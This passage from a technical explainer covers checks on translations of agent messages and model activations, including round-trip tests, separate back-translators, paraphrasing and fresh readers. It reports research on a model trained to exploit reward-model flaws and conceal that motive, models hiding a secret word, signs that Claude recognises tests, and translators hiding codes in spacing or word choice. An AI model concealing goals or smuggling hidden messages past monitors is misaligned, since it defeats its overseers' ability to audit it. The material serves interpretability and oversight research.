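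The researchers interpret this as evidence that the explanation captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might equally represent the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer, and the same edit would change the output in any of these cases. The original behaviour was also sensitive to small details, and the researchers report that it doesn't seem reproducible with the public version of Opus 4.6.

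### What the explanations contributed to audits

The strongest evidence for the explanations comes from their use by people and systems investigating models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this use on a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and concealed this from users. One supposed flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor had to discover the motive behind the model's odd behaviour.

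According to Anthropic, auditors with the explanations succeeded 12 to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without the explanations they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting the model.

The researchers trained this autoencoder on general text that did not mention the invented flaws. But they initialized it from the model with the hidden motive, so the verbalizer may have drawn on that model's knowledge as well as on the activation it was translating. The explanations did not help auditors who could search the early training data, because a simple search quickly found the documents about the flaws.

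The explanations also gave useful leads outside this game. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian well before the prompt gave any plausible reason for it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had learned to conceal a secret word. Translating the difference between their activations and those of the original model revealed the word for most of the models tested.

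These successes are compatible with the false-start experiment because an auditor needs a few good leads and a way to check them, and can discard many false claims. The training examples confirmed the suspicion about Russian, regardless of the FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the explanations for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, since those claims were more often true.

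Explanations of what a model believes are harder to confirm. Anthropic reports that the explanations showed signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs became more common when the researchers pushed the activations towards recognising a test, and generally less common when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation encoding "this prompt looks artificial" would produce the same results. Chalnev adds that a capable verbalizer might guess the original text from the activation and then draw conclusions that the model under study never reached.

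### Vectors passed between language-model agents

In some systems, language-model agents use activations as messages, sending each other hidden states or key-value caches instead of text so that they don't have to reduce their internal states to words. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a framework for this kind of communication, notes that people can read text directly but need additional tools to interpret these messages. A natural language autoencoder might suit this task, but nobody appears to have published a free-text translation of the messages, or a round trip that returns them to the receiving agent.

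The closest related work uses a small network to answer fixed questions about the messages. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two agents based on the small model Qwen3-4B. The sender had private information, passed a cache to the receiver and made a public statement. The network read facts from the cache, and the researchers compared them with the facts that the public statement implied. When they substituted a different message, the comparison detected it 93.1% of the time, at a threshold intended to limit false alarms to 5%.

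This method avoids much of the danger of relabelling because the network learned from artificial messages with known facts. But a tester who doesn't know what the agents might be discussing can't prepare such questions. Another limitation is that the network reads only a compressed version of the cache. Wang and colleagues prove that some changes to a message disappear in the compression, so the network can't detect them. The receiving agent gets the complete cache and might still respond to those changes.

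Other researchers have studied these messages without translating them. *HyLaT* (2026), which combines text and vectors, examines which parts of a message the agents attend to and whether messages from different tasks form separate clusters. Gazzaev and colleagues, and Zhang and Emu, replaced messages, which doesn't produce a description a person can read either.

To translate these messages, natural language autoencoders would need new training examples and a way to describe a message as a whole. Existing ones translate one activation at a time into as many as 500 tokens. A cache holds vectors for every token at many layers, so even at one layer, a message covering 100 tokens could produce 50,000 tokens of explanation. One advantage is that a model actually receives these messages, so testers could give it the reconstructed cache and compare its answer with the one it gave to the original.

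## Making the check harder to pass with a wrong translation

Two translators can pass the round-trip check with a wrong dictionary because nothing outside the pair determines what their English words mean. Most of the safeguards below add something from outside, such as a back-translator with its own knowledge of English, a reader, or a record of what the agents saw. The main test case is the toy protocol's shuffled dictionary, which gets both colour and shape wrong in every message. It translates *ka* (red circle) as "blue square", *ki* (red square) as "blue circle", *mu* (blue circle) as "red square" and *mo* (blue square) as "red circle".

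### A separate back-translator

The shuffled dictionary passes because its back-translator undoes the permutation *P*. Suppose the tester replaces that back-translator with another, *B*, that was trained on English elsewhere, without access to *P*. The returned message is then *B*(*P*(*F*(*m*))), and *B* does not undo *P*. The forward translator turns *ki* into "blue circle", and *B* turns "blue circle" into *mu*. All four messages come back wrong, so the exact-match rate falls from 100% to 0%, while a correct forward translator would still score 100%.

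*B* is hard to build because it has to handle both English and the protocol. A tester could build it without any translated messages by combining the original speaker with a system that matches English descriptions to pictures. The system finds a scene that fits "blue circle", and the speaker, given that scene, produces the message *mu*. Human captions determine what the English means and the speaker determines how the messages are used, so the forward translator influences neither.

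Without such a system, the tester can train two pairs of translators separately and combine the forward translator of one with the back-translator of the other. If each pair has learned a random one-to-one dictionary, only one message returns intact on average, however many messages the protocol has. If every message returns intact, the pairs must share a dictionary, but it may be a wrong one. Two pairs that learned from the same captions, or started as copies of the same language model, could easily make the same mistakes.

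A separate back-translator also stops most hidden codes from working, because it was not trained to decode them. It is less reliable against copying, since many translation systems leave unknown words unchanged.

Zhuo and colleagues tested a version of this safeguard on systems that copy. Their cross-system check translates each forward system's output back with several systems and averages the predicted quality:

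score of system *i* = (1/*M*) × Σ *f*(*B*ⱼ(*F*ᵢ(*x*)), *x*)

Here *x* is the source text, the sum runs over *M* back-translators, and *f* is a formula that predicts the forward score from the round-trip score. The researchers took groups of three to five ordinary systems in four translation directions and added statistical systems that copied unknown words. With one copying system in the group, a check with a single back-translator identified it in only one or two of the four directions. With two copying systems, it never identified them. The cross-system check identified the copying systems every time. It was less consistently helpful when the group had no copying systems. The correlation with actual quality then rose from 0.37 to 0.81 for four systems but fell from 0.58 to 0.52 for five.

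Ordinary systems also score higher when they translate their own output back. Frontull and Moser (2024), in *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation*, studied Ladin, a language with about 30,000 speakers in the Italian Dolomites. They trained three versions of one model on artificial data that came originally from a neural system, a rule-based system or a language model, and all three scored about the same against human translations. They then translated 10,000 Ladin sentences into Italian and back with every combination and measured BLEU.

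| Version that wrote the Italian | Neural version translates back | Rule-based version translates back | Language-model version translates back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 70.6 | 58.6 | 63.9 |
| Rule-based | 70.8 | 80.1 | 70.4 |
| Language model | 63.7 | 57.1 | 72.3 |

The average score is 74.3 when the same version works in both directions and 64.1 when another version translates back. Some of this gap probably comes from memory, because the sentences were also training data and each version had learned to restore them from its own predecessor's Italian. The gap also doesn't show that the Italian was wrong. The neural version lost 12 points when the rule-based version translated its Italian back, even though that Italian was about as good as the rule-based version's. A low score with a separate back-translator may therefore reflect unfamiliar wording, so the tester should also try that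 back-translator on texts known to be correct.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether shared data explained why the round trip improved their Bai translation system. The system scored 12.87 BLEU without the round trip and 15.65 with a back-translator trained on 1,000 sentence pairs that the forward system could also consult. When the forward system couldn't consult those pairs, the score was 15.88, so the gain didn't depend on shared examples. But both translators were versions of the language model Qwen-2.5 and could have shared misunderstandings from their original training.

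Wangni (2024), in *Language Models and Cycle Consistency for Self-Reflective Machine Translation*, uses one language model both to write several translations and to translate each one back, then keeps the translation whose back-translation best matches the original. The best match score can only stay the same or rise as the model tries more translations, whatever the score measures, so its rise doesn't support Wangni's argument that the score must measure quality.

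### Requiring ordinary, short English

The tester can also check the text itself. Software can reject non-English words, standardise spacing and punctuation, and calculate perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that a language model gives each token given the tokens before it, so predictable text has low perplexity. These steps catch copied symbols, much as the language penalty of Liu and colleagues did during training, and remove any information hidden in the spacing. The shuffled dictionary still passes, because it uses the same four texts as the correct one.

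Fluency is also a poor guide to accuracy in real systems. Frontull and Moser measured the perplexity of Italian translations of a Ladin *Pinocchio*.

| Italian text | Perplexity | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 697 | – |
| Multilingual model before training on Ladin data | 596 | 2.3 |
| The same model after training on correct pairs | 805 | 11.8 |
| Rule-based version from the round-trip experiment | 594 | 16.3 |

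The untrained model and the rule-based version had almost the same perplexity, although one was nearly useless. The perplexity figures are rough for Italian because they came from GPT-2, which learned mostly from English. Paradise and colleagues found a similar problem when a language model graded translations of whole Wikipedia articles by reading only the English. It rated GPT-4o-mini above GPT-5 and gave at least 90 points out of 100 to more than 94% of the translations by both. But many of GPT-4o-mini's translations scored very low when compared with the English version of the article.

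A length limit reduces how much a code can carry, but a short message can be encoded in a few words. Each six-symbol message in the experiments of Levy and colleagues carries at most 36 bits. A word chosen from a list of 1,000 common words carries almost 10 bits, so four words can encode any possible message. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also rule out most honest translations. Length limits are more useful for explanations of activations, which can run to about 500 tokens.

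### Rewording the text before translating it back

A translator can still hide a code in its choice of words after the spacing is standardised. To remove such codes, the tester can have a third system paraphrase the text and give the back-translator only the paraphrase. If a translator writes "a coloured shape" for every message and signals the scene through spacing or synonyms, its score would fall from 100% to 25%. The shuffled dictionary still passes, because "blue circle" becomes something like "a circle that is blue", and its back-translator still returns *ki*. Copying also passes if the paraphraser leaves unknown words unchanged.

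Studies of image translation show that disturbing the intermediate output doesn't always work. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (Gao, Wei and colleagues, 2021) examined a network that adds glasses to a photograph of a face and can remove them again. The picture with glasses lost wrinkles and moles, but almost all of them reappeared when the network removed the glasses. The researchers tried blurring, flipping and rotating the intermediate pictures during training, but the network still left the details out of the visible picture and passed the round trip by other means. One likely reason is that networks trained with a disturbance can develop a code that survives it. A tester should therefore use at least one kind of rewording that the translators never saw in training.

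*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) had more success with a filter. Its networks turned drawings of cell nuclei into microscope images and back. In one example, the image showed only one nucleus, but the second network recovered almost the entire drawing from it. The researchers then removed the upper half of the image frequencies, which contain the finest detail, before passing the image to the second network. After training with this filter, the returned drawing closely matched the nuclei visible in the image, even where the image differed from the original drawing. A round-trip check should work this way, so that anything missing from the intermediate output is also missing from the return.

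The researchers compared the filter with two earlier methods. They trained a separate program on the generated images and returned drawings, then measured how well it found nuclei in real images.

| Treatment of the intermediate image | Hidden information | F-score on real images |
|---|---|---|
| None | Present | 68.6 |
| Filter | None observed | 74.0 |
| Random noise | Apparently removed | 50.3 |
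| Denoising network | Reduced | 74.7 |

The results with random noise varied widely between runs (standard deviation 37 points). The denoising network scored slightly higher than the filter even though it left some hiding in place, so a good result on a later task doesn't prove that the code is gone. On a simpler set of images with less hiding, the filter raised the score only from 92.1 to 94.1.

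The filter was suitable because the drawings don't depend on fine image detail. English doesn't separate form from meaning as cleanly, and paraphrasers can add patterns of their own. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that models told to love dolphins passed this preference on through faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences.

### Changing one fact

An edit tests whether a particular word in the text has the effect an English reader would expect. The tester changes one fact, translates the edited text back into a message, and gives that message to the listener. With the correct dictionary, *ki* becomes "red square". If the tester changes "red" to "blue", the back-translation should be *mo*, and the listener should pick the blue square.

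The shuffled dictionary shows why the exact prediction matters. It translates *ki* as "blue circle", but the listener picks a red square when it receives *ki*. If the tester changes "blue" to "red", the back-translator turns "red circle" into *mo*, and the listener picks the blue square. The colour changed and the shape stayed the same, as one might expect from an edit to a colour word, but the choice is wrong because the edited text described a red circle.

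A tester who asks only whether the right kind of property changed would pass four of the 24 toy dictionaries: the correct one and the three that swap the colours, the shapes or both. If the tester instead asks whether the listener picks the scene that the edited text describes, only the correct dictionary passes. Comparing returned messages isn't enough, because someone who can't read the protocol can't tell whether *mo* is correct.

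Even an unedited text can expose relabelling this way, since the shuffled dictionary's listener picks a red square when the text says "blue circle". Edits also reveal words that the back-translator ignores. If the text contains a false description plus a code in the punctuation, changing the description does not change the returned message. Similarly, when Gao and colleagues gave the face-editing network an edited picture and asked for a different change, it tended to ignore the request and restore the original photograph.

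An edit can fail even when the translation is correct, because the protocol may have no message for the new description or the listener may not need the edited fact. Some translations are also hard to test this way. A vague one such as "a coloured shape" has no useful fact to change, and if a translation copies a symbol from the message, the tester can't predict the effect of altering it. When "rabbit" was replaced with "mouse" in an explanation of a language model's activation, the model's rhyme changed only about half the time, so testers should report the success rate over many edits, along with the rate for paraphrases that change no facts.

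### Giving the text to a fresh reader

The most direct safeguard leaves out the back-translator. A person, or a model that has never trained with the translators, reads the English and picks the scene from the listener's candidates. With the shuffled dictionary, the reader sees "blue circle" and picks the blue circle, although *ki* means the red square, so the score is 0%. If the translator copies the symbols or hides a code in vague text, the reader can only guess and scores 25% with four candidates.

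The tester should compare the reader's choice with both the speaker's target and the listener's choice on the original message. If the speaker sends an ambiguous message and the listener picks the wrong scene, a reader with a faithful translation may well make the same mistake. The candidate scenes also need to differ in the details being tested. If the choice is between a giraffe and a bus, the reader will pick correctly even if the translation adds a tree that isn't in the message.

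Researchers already use similar designs for human languages. In *Ouvia* (2026), a study of speech translation, one participant records a passage of 40 to 60 words that contains key information such as names and quantities. A second participant takes part through the translation, and a bilingual validator independently checks the translation. *ReSCUE* (2026) had four signers record 60 sentences, which three systems translated. Eight hearing participants responded to the translations, and the original signer rated each response.

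An agent can't rate a reader's response, but the tester can compare the response with a record of the scene. The validator is harder to replace, because nobody knows both English and the protocol. The tester can collect all the scenes in which the speaker sends a given message and ask people whether the translation fits each one. This would show that "goat" is too narrow a translation for a message that the speaker also sends for sheep and cows.

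### Planting wrong translators

Before trusting any of these tests, a tester can run them on an artificial protocol whose meanings are known. Haznitrama and Oh (2026) similarly validated their evaluation method in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, using controlled perturbations, several judges and human annotations. For a protocol, the tester can use translators built with specific faults. The table gives the expected results for the toy protocol if all four scenes are equally common and anyone who can't decide guesses. The last three columns show how many messages return intact.

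| Planted translator | Text for *ki* | Reader picks the right scene | Own back-translator | Own back-translator after rewording | Separate back-translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "red square" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour only | "red" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| *ka* and *ki* swapped | "red circle" | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Shuffled | "blue circle" | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
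| Copying | "ki" | 25% | 100% | Up to 100% | 25% or more |
| Hidden code | "a coloured shape" | 25% | 100% | 25% | 25% |

A single swapped pair of translations is harder to detect in a protocol with more messages. If two of 100 equally common messages have each other's translations, readers still pick correctly 98% of the time. The tester should therefore report results for each message as well as the average.

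Goldwasser and colleagues used planted languages to test their theory of translation without paired examples. They generated random networks of ten words, linked each ordered pair of words with probability 0.5, and secretly chose the correct translator from the 3,628,800 possible one-to-one word mappings. A program then searched for the mapping that made the translations most plausible. The best-scoring translator made fewer errors when the two languages agreed more closely or when there were more samples.

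The source texts of a planted language can contain their own translations. Paradise and colleagues had GPT-5 invent ten languages for alien species, with texts and English translations. When they inspected the results, they found the translations in the source texts of one language, Talhi, and removed them. A planted protocol also needs the awkward features of real ones, such as synonyms and messages that cover several scenes, or the tests will look better than they are.

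### Tests without a return trip

When agents exchange whole conversations, the order of the messages provides another test. Paradise and colleagues designed theirs for translators of animal communication. The translator works on each turn separately, without seeing the others. A judge then compares the translated conversation in its original order with shuffled versions and picks the more coherent one. For a conversation *T* of *k* turns, the loss is

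loss(*T*) = (1/(*k*! − 1)) × Σ ρ(*T*, *T*′)

where the sum runs over all the other orders *T*′, and ρ is 1 if the judge finds *T*′ more plausible and 0 if not. The score is the share of comparisons that the original order wins. A translator that simply invents fluent sentences should score about 0.5, because its sentences have no connection with their place in the conversation.

The researchers tried ten random orders per text and presented each comparison twice, swapping which version came first. Their judge, GPT-5, recognised the original order of untranslated Wikipedia paragraphs 96% of the time. They then had 15 language models translate 100 articles from languages with little data. For single articles, the correlation between the shuffling score and a comparison with the English article was 0.54. It rose to 0.96 when they averaged the scores for each translator and to 0.86 when they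 averaged them for each language. For the ten invented languages, the correlation was 0.78 when averaged by translator and 0.94 when averaged by language.

These results are promising for ranking translators, but for the invented languages, the translators had the help of a detailed description of the language and its speakers. GPT-5 created those languages, was one of the translators and judged the order.

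The test can't distinguish the toy dictionaries. The four messages are isolated descriptions that make equal sense in any order, so the correct and shuffled dictionaries both score about 0.5. In a real conversation, a thoroughly shuffled dictionary would usually produce nonsense, but a consistent swap could pass, since "Is it red?" followed by "No, it's blue" is just as coherent with the colours reversed. Paradise and colleagues also mention that if the turns begin with increasing numbers, a translator that renders only the numbers could get a perfect score, though they note that anyone who reads the output would notice this.

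The two reasons for avoiding interaction with animals are that playing sounds can disturb them and that experiments are expensive. Let ε be the cost of one observation divided by the cost of one interactive experiment. Under the researchers' assumptions, a translator learned from observations alone, on a quarter of the interactive budget, has an extra loss of at most about √(6ε) on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε is 1/2400, this is 0.05. For artificial agents, an experiment may cost no more than an observation. If the costs are equal, ε is 1 and the bound is about 2.4, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1. A tester who can replay the listener therefore has little reason to avoid doing so.

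### One study from start to finish

Suppose a developer presents a translator for agents that play a picture game with four candidates per round. A tester could proceed as follows.

1. Set aside 400 rounds that none of the translators have seen, including the scenes, the messages and the listener's choices. Write down the tests and pass marks in advance, and list the data that each system learned from.
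2. Give the listener messages from other rounds. If its choices hardly change, find rounds where the message matters.
3. Run the planted translators through all the remaining steps, and repair any test that misses a fault it should catch.
4. Translate the 400 messages. Standardise the spacing and punctuation, and count any text that isn't English as a failure.
5. Give the texts to fresh readers. As controls, give other readers texts from the wrong rounds and human descriptions of the right scenes.
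6. Run the round trip with the translator's own back-translator and with a separate one, each with and without rewording. Apply both the content check and the behaviour check.
7. Change one fact in 100 texts and paraphrase another 100 without changing any facts. Check whether the listener picks the scene that each text describes.
8. If the messages form conversations, add the shuffling test.

The reader test comes before the round trip because it directly measures what the English conveys. If readers do no better with the right texts than with texts from the wrong rounds, the translation fails even if its round-trip score is high. With 400 rounds, the 95% margin of error is at most about 5 percentage points for the average but much larger for any rare message.

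Step 6 needs its own controls. *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) compares protocols with two baselines, one that shuffles the agents' messages and one that samples the same number of random messages. A tester can adapt both, using shuffled returns to measure how often returns match by chance and random strings to catch translators that only spell out the symbols.

The combination of scores then helps to locate the problem.

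| Own back-translator | Separate back-translator | Readers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The two translators share a relabelling or a hidden code |
| High | High | Low | Both back-translators share the same error, or both copy symbols |
| High | Low | High | The separate back-translator is weak or can't handle the wording |
| Low | Low | High | The protocol has synonyms, or the texts omit distinctions that the readers didn't need |

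The published report should give every score with its controls and margin of error, the number of rejected texts, and the results for the planted translators. It should also print a random sample of translations beside their scenes, because hand-picked examples may be better than typical ones.
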